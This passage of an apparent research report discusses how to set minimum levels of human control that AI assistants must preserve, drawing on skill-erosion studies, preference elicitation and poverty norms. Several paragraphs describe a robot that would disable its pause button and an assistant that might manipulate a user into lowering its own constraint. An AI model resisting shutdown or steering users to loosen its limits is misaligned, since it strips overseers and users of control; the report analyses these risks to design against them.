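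The designer therefore needs a fallback. One option is for the assistant to choose whichever action leaves her closest to the threshold. But the assistant would then aim only at her measured control until she recovers, so it might press her to get up too early. The inaction baseline works better here. She would have caught flu without the assistant too, so the reference level falls to the 4 situations she can control from bed and rises again as she recovers. This requires a model that can separate the effects of the illness from those of the assistant. Without one, someone other than the assistant could lower the threshold for a stated period, after which the old threshold returns, so that the change doesn't become another downward reset.

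### A low level stays low

One objection to this approach is that it protects people in proportion to what they already have. If the lift has been broken for years when the assistant arrives, the wheelchair user has 16 situations and the threshold is 14.4. For a neighbour with a working lift, the threshold is 57.6. The person who most needs more control gets the weakest guarantee, and the rule never requires anyone to repair the lift.

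One reply is that a floor is only meant to prevent losses. The assistant's main objective can include improvements, and resetting the floor upward can then protect them. But this works only if someone has given the assistant that objective. A more reliable remedy is to add a second floor that doesn't depend on the person's history and apply whichever is higher. The person may then start out below the floor, so the designer must also specify how quickly the assistant has to bring them up to it.

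### With the assistant switched off

The other main objection is that the person has two current levels, one with the assistant on and one with it off. Suppose that when the assistant is off, she can drive the chair with a joystick and lock or unlock the front door from a wall panel, but can't work the lift. She then has 8 × 2 = 16 situations, compared with 64 when the assistant is on.

If the designer measures the reference level with the assistant off but checks the floor with it on, the threshold is 14.4, and the assistant may remove three-quarters of what the person normally has. If the designer makes both measurements with the assistant on, the threshold is 57.6, and the person falls below it whenever she switches the assistant off. An assistant that must keep her from falling below the floor in every later state would then have to stop her from switching it off.

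Heitzig and Potham found a similar problem in a robot that maximises human power. In one simulation, a person had 100 bits of power with the robot running and 90 with it paused. The robot left its pause button working only if it expected the person to press the button on fewer than about one in eleven opportunities. The more power the person loses when the robot is paused, the more reason the robot has to disable the button.

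The designer can avoid this with two floors. The first applies while the assistant is on, and its reference level is measured then. The second applies to what the person could do if the assistant were off. Its reference level should be measured before installation, so that nobody can lower it by removing the wall panel. The second also limits the damage if the assistant fails.

### Does assistance reduce unaided skill?

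What she can do with the assistant off depends on her own skills as well as on the house. If she hasn't touched the wall panel for two years and has forgotten how it works, she can reach 8 situations without the assistant and still 64 with it. Research on whether AI assistance erodes skills is recent and mixed, and it measures performance on particular tasks, not control in any of the senses above.

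The choice of baseline matters here too. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) defines a "skilling effect" as the difference between people's unaided decisions after repeated assistance and the decisions they would have made if they had never received it. This applies the inaction baseline to a skill. Comparing people with their own earlier performance uses the starting state as the baseline instead, and the two baselines can give different results for learners.

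*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) studied people who solved logic puzzles alone, then with or without access to an AI, then alone again. From the first phase to the last, their score per unit of time rose by 1.95 without AI, by 1.66 when AI help was expensive and by 1.32 when it was cheap. Every group improved, so a floor set at people's starting skill would show no loss. But the group with cheap AI improved about a third less than the group without AI, though the statistical evidence for this difference is weak. AI users also scored higher with help than they later did alone, which is a reason to measure assisted and unassisted performance separately.

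The largest set of experiments here is in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), which reports three randomised trials with 1,222 people in total. In the first, participants solved 12 fraction problems, and one group had a chatbot that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone three more problems. The AI group solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

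That gap may be overstated, because the researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three practice problems, and the chatbot could have helped weak participants pass that test. In the second trial, they screened everyone before offering any help, and the difference shrank to 71% against 77%. In the third trial, which used reading comprehension, the figures were 76% against 89%.

During a colonoscopy, AI software can mark possible growths on the screen. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such software. In procedures without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the software arrived and 22.4% in the three months after. The study did not randomise patients, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*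 (2026) lists published objections, including that the two groups of patients differed in ways that affect detection and that the number of adenomas per procedure did not fall significantly.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after they used such software. They counted procedures in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. Neither the experienced nor the inexperienced doctors' results changed significantly between the first phase and the last.

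The last column of the table gives unaided performance after AI use as a percentage of the reference level, so readers can compare it with κ.

| Study | Reference level | Unaided, after AI | Fraction kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, first fractions trial | 74% (people without AI) | 57% | 77% |
| Liu and colleagues, second fractions trial | 77% (people without AI) | 71% | 92% |
| Liu and colleagues, reading trial | 89% (people without AI) | 76% | 85% |
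| Polish colonoscopy study | 28.4% (before AI) | 22.4% | 79% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, experienced doctors | 28.3% (before AI) | 27.2% | 96% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, inexperienced doctors | 31.9% (before AI) | 36.3% | 114% |

With κ = 0.9, three of the six results fall below the floor. The Norwegian results are less reassuring than they look. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error extends down to a detection rate of roughly 23%, or 82% of the reference level, so the study can't rule out a drop below the 90% floor. For the inexperienced doctors, the apparent gain almost disappears once the analysis accounts for which doctor performed each procedure, and three of the seven doctors performed 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase.

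Several smaller studies found that people learned less when they used AI. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 85% of students who had worked without AI could accurately recall a line of their own code right after the session, compared with 48% of those who had used it. The students without AI also spent nearly twice as long on one of the tasks, which may explain part of the gap. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial by Shen and Tamkin in which software engineers who learned a new code library with AI scored 17% lower on a later quiz.

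By contrast, in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students with access to AI during a study session did better on a later test taken without it. The session alone raised scores by 1.02 standard deviations, and AI access added about a quarter of that. A smaller advantage remained a week later. Some students broke the test rules, but excluding them still left an advantage of 0.15 to 0.27 standard deviations.

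How people use the assistant may explain much of this disagreement. In the second trial by Liu and colleagues, the 61% of AI users who mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems on their own. Those who asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as the control group. All the groups had done about equally well on the pretest, but people chose how to use the chatbot, so the difference may partly reflect motivation.

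If the pattern is causal, an assistant could offer hints for the skills the floor covers, which would maintain the person's unaided skill without refusing to help. Not every skill needs a floor. *ComBodied Agents* suggests that near-complete delegation may be acceptable for routine, low-risk tasks that people can reverse. For the wheelchair user, that might include adjusting the blinds but not unlocking the front door, which she may one day have to do from the wall panel.

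## Thresholds set by the person

The wheelchair user may not mind forgetting how to adjust the blinds, yet be determined never to lose the use of the wall panel. A minimum set as a fraction of her current level doesn't reflect this difference. But she can't state her preference in bits. To choose between a minimum of 4 bits and one of 5, she would need to know that locking the front door lowers the measure by 1 bit and stopping the lift lowers it by 2. She would also have to mind the second loss about twice as much as the first. People think about what they want to be able to do, so a designer has to ask about that and convert the answers into a threshold.

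### Naming options that must stay open

Suppose a neighbour who also uses a wheelchair lives in a third-floor flat and tells his assistant, "I can always leave the flat alone within ten minutes." Someone has to go through that sentence with him before the assistant can check it.

- **"Leave the flat"** turns out to mean reaching the street, so the lift matters as well as his own front door.
- **"Alone"** means that no other person helps. He counts the assistant as his own equipment, so it may open the door for him. If he didn't, the condition would have to hold with the assistant off.
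- **"Within ten minutes"** sets a deadline on T, the number of minutes until he first reaches the street.
- **"Always"** can't mean every time, because lifts break down. He says he could put up with one failure a month. He goes out about twice a day, or 60 times a month, so the required probability is 59/60, or 98.3%. He also doesn't mean when he is in bed.

The result is a condition on reachability:

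max over π of P(T ≤ 10 | s, π) ≥ 59/60, for every state s in which he is in his chair

Here π covers the courses of action he could take himself. The state s describes the flat but not whether the lift is working, so breakdowns count as chance. Otherwise the condition would fail whenever the lift was out of order, whatever the assistant did. With a discount factor, quicker exits on good days could make up for extra failures, which a deadline with a probability doesn't allow.

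Suppose the door opens on command 99.8% of the time and the lift works 99% of the time. He needs two minutes to reach the lift and two more to ride down and cross the lobby, which leaves six minutes for the lift to arrive. If a working lift arrives within six minutes 99.9% of the time, his chance of getting out in time is 0.998 × 0.99 × 0.999, or 98.7%, which meets the floor. Now suppose the assistant starts asking whether he is sure and has his coat, which takes a minute. A working lift arrives within the remaining five minutes only 99% of the time, so the questions alone lower his chance to 97.8%, which is below the floor.

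The options a person names can also show what the model leaves out. In interviews described in *Multiple Ways of Working with Users to Develop Physically Assistive Robots* (2024), people who might use a robotic arm said they wanted time without a caregiver present. If the neighbour wants to go out without his sister hearing about it, the model must include whom the assistant informs. However, this method protects only the options he thinks to name.

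### Choosing between described situations

Some people find it easier to judge a situation than to write a list. The designer can describe an evening in the house with the front door locked, with the lift stopped, or with both, and ask whether each would be acceptable. If the situations are already ranked by measured control, five yes-or-no questions can find the cut-off among up to 31 of them, because each answer halves the range.

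Suppose the wheelchair user accepts a locked front door, which leaves her 32 reachable states, and rejects a stopped lift, which leaves 16. Her threshold is then above 16 and no higher than 32. If she instead accepts the stopped lift and rejects the locked door, no threshold on the count fits her answers, and the front door needs a separate condition.

Asking people to compare every pair of options is much slower. Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026), in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, tested three kinds of question on ten adults with paralysis. Participants watched videos of a robot fetching things in a kitchen, then gave their preferences about its speed, its distance from them and how often it notified them.

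| Method | Average time | Completed? |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | 4 min 10 s | Yes |
| Comments in their own words | 6 min 16 s | Yes |
| Choices between pairs | 30 min (time limit) | About 41 of 153 |

At that pace, all 153 comparisons would have taken nearly two hours. The comments took longer than the questionnaire, but participants rated them less mentally and physically demanding.

A language model then turned each person's comments into rules with a default, any exceptions and a reason. For example, a rule might keep the robot at a medium distance, but further away when it approaches from the side, because the person felt uneasy. The model next converted the rules into yes-or-no decision trees. Two experts checked how all 42 rules were carried over into the trees and found no errors. In pilot tests, converting comments directly into trees had caused serious logical errors.

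These preferences are about how a robot behaves, not what a person must remain able to do. But the same intermediate step would work for a sentence like the neighbour's, because he could read the rule and the reason for it and correct them before the rule took effect.

### Setting a level of assistance

A person can also set a threshold by trying a device and adjusting it. Gopinath, Jain and Argall (2016), in *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics*, let people do this with a robotic arm that blends two commands:

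arm's movement = (1 − α) × user's command + α × robot's command

At α = 0 the user has full manual control, and at α = 1 the robot does everything. As the robot becomes more confident about which object the user wants, α rises, up to a cap. When participants said "more" or "less", an operator adjusted the cap and the confidence levels at which help began and peaked. The adjustments got smaller whenever a participant reversed direction. The process took ten minutes on average.

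A cap of 0.6 on the robot's share resembles a floor because it leaves the user at least 40% of every command, but it doesn't guarantee her the same share of control over the result. If she steers left and the robot, at its cap, steers right at the same speed, the arm moves right at a fifth of that speed. A designer would still have to check what she can reach at her chosen setting.

Seventeen people, four of them with spinal cord injuries, each customised the arm for two tasks. Compared with maximum assistance, which they had already tried, the setting they chose was clearly slower in 7 of the 34 rounds and required more switching between the joystick's modes in 14. Some people therefore gave up performance to keep more control. From the first task to the second, participants with injuries asked for more help on average and those without injuries asked for less, so a designer who based the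 setting on uninjured volunteers could have misjudged how much help people with injuries wanted.

### Correcting the assistant in use

Corrections require no foresight, because the person can object when something goes wrong. *FEAST* (Jenamani, Silver and colleagues, 2025) describes a feeding robot built on this principle after a study of needs with 19 care recipients and two community researchers. Users say or type what they want changed. According to *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026), a language model then edits the structured plan the robot follows. The researchers tested the robot in two people's homes, with three meals each. These tests show that the method can work, but not how often it fails.

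Corrections catch only the losses that a person notices, and only afterwards. Silence is also hard to interpret. *ComBodied Agents* gives the example of an older adult who misses a dose of medication, which could be due to forgetting, confusion, side effects or deliberate refusal. Similarly, a wheelchair user who stops going to the garden may have lost interest or given up on a slow door. An assistant can reasonably raise a threshold after a complaint, but it shouldn't lower one because nobody has complained.

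### What people choose

The evidence on how much control people want comes from studies of preferred assistance. None of the studies here asked participants for a minimum.

In *Exploring Control Authority Preferences in Robotic Arm Assistance for Power Wheelchair Users*, Styler, Deng and colleagues (2024) asked ten power wheelchair users to make popcorn with a robotic arm. The participants first used software that performed the fine movements on request, then controlled the whole task with a joystick.

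| | Joystick only | With software |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 940 s | 328 s |
| Average mode switches | 165 | 17 |
| Placed the lid at the first attempt | 30% | 90% |
| Preferred this method | 7 people | Nobody |

The other three preferred a version that let them drive the arm and ask for help at any point. Participants who preferred the joystick spoke of independence and accomplishment. Several participants also liked having the software as a backup for days when they were tired or ill. Their preferred level of help varied with their health, but a minimum such as "I can always take back the joystick" could stay the same. The study recruited at a sports event for veterans, which may attract unusually self-reliant people, and everyone tried the software first.

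In *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* (Douglas, Di Vincenzo and colleagues, 2026), thirty healthy adults used brain signals and eye movements to direct simulated kitchen robots, and they generally preferred full automation. They rated the most manual mode worst for performance, ease of use and even sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's actions and their results. This is probably because brain signals are noisy and the manual mode required more commands that the system could misread. People who prefer automation may therefore prefer it because it gives them more reliable control.

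A person may also want separate thresholds for different parts of life, because how much control they prefer can depend on the task. For *Preserving Sense of Agency*, Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) described four household robots to 21 young adults in a survey. Participants mostly preferred robots that act on their own for fetching the mail, but preferred to control the robot themselves for preparing a snack for a child with allergies.

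The survey also compared two robots that act on their own. The estimated sense of agency, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 2.5 if the user had taught the robot and 1.5 if the manufacturer had programmed it. This suggests that users can keep some sense of control by writing the rules, even when the robot does the work.

However, a person can feel in control while having few options. *Control Without Control* (2026) studied users of two assistive robots. In 11 of 15 relevant responses for one robot and 13 of 15 for the other, people described feeling in control when the robot seemed to respond to them. A rough idea of how the robot worked could be enough to give them this feeling. Someone who sets a threshold by how in control she feels might therefore accept a responsive assistant that leaves her few options.

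### Giving up options on purpose

The main argument for letting people set their own threshold is that they often give up options willingly, for instance by having a child. Parents have fewer choices about where to go on holiday, but an assistant shouldn't obstruct a couple who want a baby. With a threshold based on their current level, having the child might count as a loss. If the couple set the threshold themselves, they can lower it for travel and leave it unchanged for everything else.

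People also differ in how much help they want with decisions. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) uses 3,000 simulated requests to test chatbots for six behaviours that support human agency. These include asking clarifying questions and leaving important decisions to the user, even when the user asks the chatbot to decide.

Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that some users may prefer assistants with lower scores, and they advise against trying to maximise the score. An experienced user may know that her request is vague and still want a good guess immediately. Someone else may want a chatbot as a companion, although a chatbot loses points on the test for agreeing to a close relationship. A threshold that no user could change would force the same choice on all of them.

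### When people learn to want less

A well-known weakness of asking people what they want is that they may have unconsciously stopped wanting what they can't have. The philosopher Jon Elster discussed these adaptive preferences in *Sour Grapes* (1983) and distinguished them from a deliberate decision to want less. The economist Amartya Sen cited a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after a famine. About half the widowers reported being ill or in indifferent health, but hardly any of the widows did, although the widows were generally worse off.

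If the lift has been broken for years, the wheelchair user may not mention the upper storey when someone asks which options she must keep. The broken lift would then lower the threshold she sets, just as it would lower one set as a fraction of her current level, but hers would look like a free choice.

One remedy is for the designer to have the lift repaired, let her use it for a few weeks and then ask. If that is impossible, the designer can ask what she would want to keep if the lift worked. These questions help to distinguish resignation from a settled preference, though not perfectly, since a few weeks may not undo years of habit.

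The opposite mistake is to dismiss her answer because an outsider finds it too modest. An observer of the popcorn study might have concluded that the joystick users didn't know what was good for them. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum proposed a minimum level for a list of central capabilities, which applies whatever people have learned to want but leaves them free not to use those capabilities. For example, a person with enough food may still choose to fast. A designer can apply this idea by adding a second minimum below the one the person sets, which would keep the lift available to her without requiring her to go upstairs.

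### When the assistant influences the answer

An assistant that asks the person where to set the threshold could loosen its own constraint by influencing the answer. It could offer to "stop bothering you with confirmations", or ask late in the evening when the person is tired. Even without intending to, an assistant trained on user approval might learn which wording gets people to agree.

*HumanAgencyBench* includes a test of whether chatbots push people away from unusual values. For example, a simulated user who cares more about palindromes than money might have to choose between them. Anthropic's models supported agency best overall but did worst on this test. Chatbots could similarly push a user away from an unusual threshold.

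User ratings are a poor check on such pressure. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with the chatbot Claude that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which users handed over value judgements or personal decisions. Even the most common kind, distorted beliefs, had severe cases in fewer than one in 1,000 of the 1.5 million conversations examined. In a separate sample of over 500,000 user-rated interactions, those with moderate or severe potential for any of these harms were rated positively more often than average.

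Ratings were well below average when conversations showed signs that users had made judgements or taken actions that weren't true to their values. Some had sent messages drafted by the AI and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". But when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, ratings were still above average, perhaps because those users hadn't noticed that the beliefs were false.

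The study doesn't show how the same users would have rated different replies, and it concerns beliefs and values more than available options. Still, it is a good reason not to treat satisfaction as consent to a lower threshold. Someone other than the assistant, such as an occupational therapist, could ask the questions from a fixed script. The designer could also bar the assistant from suggesting a lower threshold, and record the person's exact words whenever they suggest one.

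### Changing a threshold

A person may also regret her choice. If the threshold is too high, the assistant refuses help she wants, but she can lower it. If it is too low, she may lose the means of raising it, for example because the assistant removes the wall panel where she changes her settings. The ability to revise the threshold therefore needs its own floor, which she can't waive. Like the neighbour's sentence, this floor can be a condition on reachability. From every state, she must be able to change the setting within, say, five minutes, with high probability and without the assistant's cooperation.

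A waiting period can protect the wheelchair user from lowering her threshold hastily. Britain's Gambling Commission requires gambling websites to apply a similar rule to the spending limits customers set for themselves. A customer can tighten a limit at once, but loosening it takes at least 24 hours and a second confirmation. Tightening a minimum means raising it. If the wheelchair user asks on Monday to lower her threshold from 32 to 16, the assistant could keep it at 32 until Thursday and then ask her to confirm. If she raises it, the change applies immediately, though the assistant may need time to restore options it has already closed.

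A three-day wait would be far too long when she wants to go to bed, so she also needs temporary exemptions that start at once and end when she asks or at a set time. The assistant should grant one only if it can undo the effects. For example, it could grant one to help her into bed, but not to sell her wheelchair.

The hardest case is a person who can no longer make such decisions. One precedent is the advance directive, in which people state what medical treatment they would refuse if they later couldn't decide. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 lets people withdraw such a refusal while they still have the capacity to decide, without putting the withdrawal in writing. An advance refusal of life-sustaining treatment must be written, signed and witnessed. A refusal is invalid if the person has since done something clearly inconsistent with it.

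The wheelchair user could write a similar directive for her assistant in case she develops dementia. She could ask it never to lock the front door at night, which would leave her later self free to go out or stay in but might put her in danger. She could instead ask it to lock the door if she starts to wander, which would restrict her later self, who may object and no longer understand the reason for the lock. Because the second request takes an option away, it should require more formality than the first, such as a witness and regular renewal while she can still decide.

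## Thresholds taken from population norms

A person with advanced dementia may be unable to say what she wants to keep, and a minimum set as a fraction of her current level protects her poorly if that level is already low. The designer can instead base the minimum on what other people can do. Searches up to December 2026 found no published norms for empowerment, or for any other measure of control described so far, so a designer can't look up how many bits of empowerment a 75-year-old typically has. But health economists, transport researchers and others have set minimum levels for what people can do or reach, and they have met most of the problems that a norm for control would bring.

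### Three rules on one set of numbers

Being "below the norm" can mean having less than nearly everyone else, less than some fraction of the typical level, or less than a person needs. Suppose a survey of 20 people in their seventies counts the situations each can bring about at home within ten minutes.

| Situations | 8 | 12 | 20 | 40 | 64 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 3 |

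The tenth percentile of this distribution is 12, the lowest count with at least a tenth of the people at or below it. A relative threshold is a share of the average or the median (the middle value). The median is 40, so a threshold of half the median is 20. An absolute standard comes from a judgement about needs. If a panel decides that an older person needs the use of eight rooms, the front door and one other on-off device, the threshold is 8 × 2 × 2 = 32, regardless of the survey results.

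One person is below the tenth percentile, three are below half the median and six are below the panel's standard. The rules differ even more when people's control changes. In the table, the number of people below each threshold is in brackets.

| Change | Tenth percentile | Half the median | Panel's standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 (1) | 20 (3) | 32 (6) |
| The six people with the least lose half | 6 (1) | 20 (6) | 32 (6) |
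| Everyone loses half | 6 (1) | 10 (3) | 32 (11) |
| The other 14 people double their count | 12 (1) | 40 (6) | 32 (6) |

Only one person is ever below the tenth percentile, so the number of people below it can't be used to judge whether people have enough. A threshold of half the median detects when a group falls behind, including when everyone else moves ahead, but it doesn't detect a loss that everyone shares. The panel's standard detects a shared loss but doesn't respond when others gain, which is right if only needs matter and wrong if falling behind is itself a harm.

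The choice of unit affects only the half-the-median rule. Converting situations to bits keeps everyone in the same order, so the tenth percentile and the panel's standard pick out the same people in either unit. But half the median in bits corresponds to only about 6 situations, and nobody in the survey has that few.

### Jobs within reach

Transport researchers count the jobs or services a person can get to in a given time, which is close to counting reachable states. Klumpenhouwer and Karner (2025), in *Where to Draw The Line*, compared three ways to set a minimum for access to jobs by public transport, using data from seven US urban regions. One used a share of the region's jobs, another compared public transport with driving, and the third used population percentiles.

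The number of people below the line depended heavily on where the researchers drew it, both for shares of all jobs and for comparisons with driving. Percentiles seemed better suited to comparing demographic groups, which is plausible because a percentile fixes the total share of people below it, so only the makeup of that group can vary. Klumpenhouwer and Karner concluded that, by most reasonable definitions, more than 80% of an area's residents might count as disadvantaged.

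Many people fell below even a much lower threshold. The American Planning Association's *Uncovering JAPA* describes a study of people with incomes below the official poverty line in 49 US metropolitan areas. The minimum was 1% of the jobs a person could reach by car. If a driver could reach 500,000 jobs, a bus passenger would need to reach only 5,000. Nearly 11 million people fell short. A comparison between groups had not revealed this shortfall, because disadvantaged minorities often had better access to public transport than more advantaged groups.

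Counting the people below a line also hides how far below it they are. In the invented survey, the panel's standard finds six people both before and after those six lose half their options. Klumpenhouwer and Karner used a family of poverty measures, named after the economists Foster, Greer and Thorbecke, that can include the depth of the shortfall:

P_α = (1/N) × the sum, over everyone below τ, of ((τ − M) / τ)^α

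N is the number of people surveyed, M is each person's level and τ is the threshold. With α = 0, the formula gives the share of people below the threshold, which stays at 30%. With α = 1, it gives the average shortfall as a fraction of the threshold, counting people who aren't below it as zero. This rises from 0.16 to 0.23. With α = 2, large shortfalls count for more, and the result doubles from 0.09 to 0.18. A company that supplies assistants to thousands of homes could use these figures to see how its customers are doing overall, but each home would still need its own minimum.

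None of this shows what the minimum should be. Ramos and Schwanen observe in *Towards accessibility thresholds* that only a few transport studies have tried to specify which opportunities people must be able to reach or how much choice they need.

### What members of the public called enough

ICECAP-A is a questionnaire about what adults feel able to do and be. It has one question each on stability, attachment, autonomy, achievement and enjoyment, with answers from 1 (none) to 4 (full). Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence allows researchers to use it when they assess whether social care is worth its cost.

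Kinghorn (2019), in *Using deliberative methods to establish a sufficient state of capability well-being*, asked 62 members of the public in eight one-day workshops to decide what level is sufficient. The workshops took place in the West Midlands of England between August and November 2016, according to *Proxy responses to ICECAP-A*. Participants read about invented people who needed care, discussed what public services could do for them, and voted. Representatives of each workshop then met and agreed on level 3 for all five questions. For autonomy, level 3 is "I am able to be independent in many things".

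Al-Janabi, Peters and colleagues had already given the questionnaire to 418 British adults in 2010 for *An investigation of the construct validity of the ICECAP-A capability measure* (2012). Their results show how many people would have fallen below the threshold.

| Question | Below level 3 | Below level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | 83 | 12 |
| Attachment | 37 | 6 |
| Autonomy | 52 | 5 |
| Achievement | 120 | 10 |
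| Enjoyment | 71 | 10 |

A person misses the standard by falling short on any one question. At least 120 people (29%) therefore missed it, and as many as 363 (87%) did if nobody fell short on more than one question. Before the workshops, Mitchell, Roberts and colleagues (2016) had used both level 3 and level 2 as illustrations in *Applying the Capability Approach in Health Economic Evaluations*. If the standard had been level 2, one step lower on the four-step scale, nearly everyone would have met it, and only 12 to 43 people (3% to 10%) would have missed it.

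The workshops in *Eliciting a monetary threshold for a year of sufficient capability* (Kinghorn and Afentou, 2021) are the closest precedent for a public decision about a minimum level of capability, but participants had to find a state in which society could leave a person without any claim to publicly funded support. They worried about weakening people's incentive to help themselves, about state intrusion and about what public services could realistically achieve. These are reasons to limit public support, but they give an assistant no reason to take options away from someone, so a panel convened to set a floor for assistants might well choose a higher level.

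The questionnaire is also too broad for an assistant to check before each action. An assistant can predict whether the wheelchair user will still be able to get out if it locks a door, but it can hardly predict whether she will still have quite a lot of love and friendship. A designer would need to turn the autonomy question into named options, such as being able to leave the flat, which is what the neighbour wanted.

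### Poverty lines

Income poverty lines can also be relative or absolute. The usual relative line in Britain is 60% of median household income. The World Bank's line for extreme poverty is absolute. In June 2025 the Bank raised it from $2.15 to $3.00 per person per day, after new data on prices and on the poverty lines that poor countries set. The revision raised its estimate of the number of people below the line in 2022 from 713 million to 838 million, although nobody had become poorer.

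The global Multidimensional Poverty Index measures poverty by ten indicators of health, education and living standards instead of income. *Moderate Multidimensional Poverty Index* explains that the index needs two kinds of cut-off. One sets when a household is deprived on each indicator, such as schooling, where it is deprived if no member aged ten or over has completed six years. The other sets how much weight a person's deprivations must add up to for them to count as poor, which is a third of the total. Malnutrition has a weight of one sixth, so a household with a malnourished member but no other deprivation doesn't count as poor. In 2025, 1.1 billion people were poor by this measure.

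Mitchell and colleagues drew on this method for ICECAP-A but required level 3 on every question, so a person who scores lower on even one falls below the threshold. Their version suits a floor better, because a rule that allowed any loss of less than a third could leave individual options unprotected, as a floor on an average does.

### One list or several

The indicators and the questionnaire both draw on the capability approach, which measures how well off people are by what they can do and be. Its two main theorists disagree about whether there should be a single list of what matters, and their disagreement is relevant to who should write an absolute standard.

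In *Women and Human Development* (2000) and later books, Nussbaum bases her argument for a threshold on human dignity. She argues that a life worthy of a human being requires certain abilities, including bodily health, affiliation with others and control over one's environment. These abilities differ in kind, so having more of one doesn't make up for lacking another. Each person also counts separately, so a high average doesn't excuse leaving someone without them. A just society must therefore bring every person up to a threshold on each of ten central capabilities. In this report's terms, that means a separate inequality for each person on each capability.

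Sen accepts that particular purposes need lists, but in *Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason* (2004) he objects to one fixed list that theorists draw up without public discussion. He gives the example of India, where focusing on basic education and health was reasonable at independence in 1947. Since then, internet access has become an important capability too. A list fixed in 1947 would have omitted it, and people who had no say in the list would have had no obvious way to add it.

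Nussbaum can reply that her items are general enough to cover such changes, that she treats the list as open to revision, and that local bargaining over the list could let powerful people leave out whatever they want to deny others. But items this general don't set an exact threshold. She leaves that to each society, so even a reader who accepts her whole argument doesn't get a number from it.

Researchers who build questionnaires have followed both authors. According to *An initiative to develop capability-adjusted life years in Sweden (CALY-SWE)*, the developers of one family of questionnaires matched their items to Nussbaum's list, so they included questions about play and other species. ICECAP-A's five questions came from interviews with the public, while the Swedish questionnaire's came from a panel of civil society representatives. Heitzig and Potham write that one problem with approaches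 of this kind is the difficulty of compiling a list of fundamental capabilities.

For an assistant, a short fixed list could cover what almost any user needs, such as leaving the building, calling for help and switching the assistant off. Users and their representatives could decide what else to include for each kind of home.

### When the norm is out of reach

A norm for the general population may be impossible for a disabled person to meet. Research on life-space, the area through which a person moves in daily life, shows how this can happen. The most widely used questionnaire asks older adults how often in the past four weeks they went to each of five zones, from the rooms outside their bedroom to places beyond their town. As *Association between social support and life space mobility in older patients* sets out, each zone scores

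zone number × frequency × independence

Frequency runs from 1 (less than weekly) to 4 (daily). Independence is 2 for someone who needs no help, 1.5 for someone who uses only equipment and 1 for someone who needs another person's help. The maximum total for the five zones is 120 points, and researchers commonly describe a total below 60 as restricted. *Elderly Activity Life-Space Envelopes (EASE)* cites reviews in which the worldwide average was 66.8 and 42% of people were restricted.

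Suppose two neighbours make the same trips. They leave the bedroom and the house every day, go round the neighbourhood four to six times a week and across town one to three times a week, and occasionally go further. The one who walks unaided scores 68, while the one who uses a wheelchair scores 51 and counts as restricted. Someone who always needs a human helper can score at most 60, and only by visiting all five of these zones every day.

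Dropping the independence factor would give the same trips the same score, but it would ignore the control a person can lose by needing a helper, like the neighbour who wants to go out without his sister knowing. Keeping the factor means that if an AI assistant replaces a human carer and counts as equipment, the person's score rises by half even if they make no more trips.

Nussbaum gives a different reply in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006). She keeps the same threshold for disabled people because a lower one would make it too easy to blame an impairment for what a ramp or a carer could put right. This is persuasive for a government deciding what to provide, but it can leave an assistant with no permitted action, as the wheelchair user's flu did. The designer can keep the norm and still avoid this by requiring

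M(s) ≥ min(τ, M₀)

where τ is the norm and M₀ is what the person would have if the assistant did nothing. Someone who could manage only 10 situations without the assistant's intervention must keep those 10, even if the norm is 32. Closing the gap to 32 is then a matter for the assistant's main objective.

### Whom to compare her with

Another way to make a norm attainable is to base it on people in similar circumstances. Suppose eight of the 20 people in the invented survey use wheelchairs, and their counts are 8, 12, 12, 20, 20, 40, 40 and 64. Their tenth percentile is 8 and half their median is 10, compared with 12 and 20 for the whole group. Under the relative rule, a wheelchair user with 64 situations could then lose 54 of them and still meet the norm for wheelchair users.

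If wheelchair users have few options because of stairs and narrow doors, a threshold based on their average builds in the effects of bad buildings. The designer should therefore compare a wheelchair user with others in well-adapted homes, so that the threshold allows for differences that no adaptation could remove but not for those that a better building would. Matching for age raises a similar problem. If people commonly lose control at 80, an age-matched threshold drops on her eightieth birthday, and the assistant may then remove options that she can still use.

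Where people live can matter even more. *Validation of the interview-based life-space assessment in institutionalized settings (LSA-IS)* used an institutional version of the life-space questionnaire. The average score among 117 residents was 12.7, with a standard deviation of 9.0. A threshold one standard deviation below that average would be under 4 points, so an assistant that met it could still leave a resident almost confined to her room. Some of these residents are frail, but routines and locked doors may also keep scores low, and we can't tell from the average how much each contributes.

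Norms also vary between countries. In *Capability of well-being*, which tested Hungarian versions of the ICECAP questionnaires, 43% of respondents chose the top level for achievement, compared with 18% in the British survey. The Hungarian figure covers only people aged 18 to 64, while 29% of the British sample was older, and translation may also affect the answers. If a designer used the Hungarian figures to set a threshold for a British user, the threshold could reflect any of these differences.

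Changing the questionnaire can shift scores as much as changing the group surveyed. In *Measuring capability wellbeing in adults at different stages of life*, people in kidney care completed both ICECAP-A and the version for older people. Their scores on the two differed by 0.07 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. An earlier survey had found about the same gap between people who were housebound and people who weren't.

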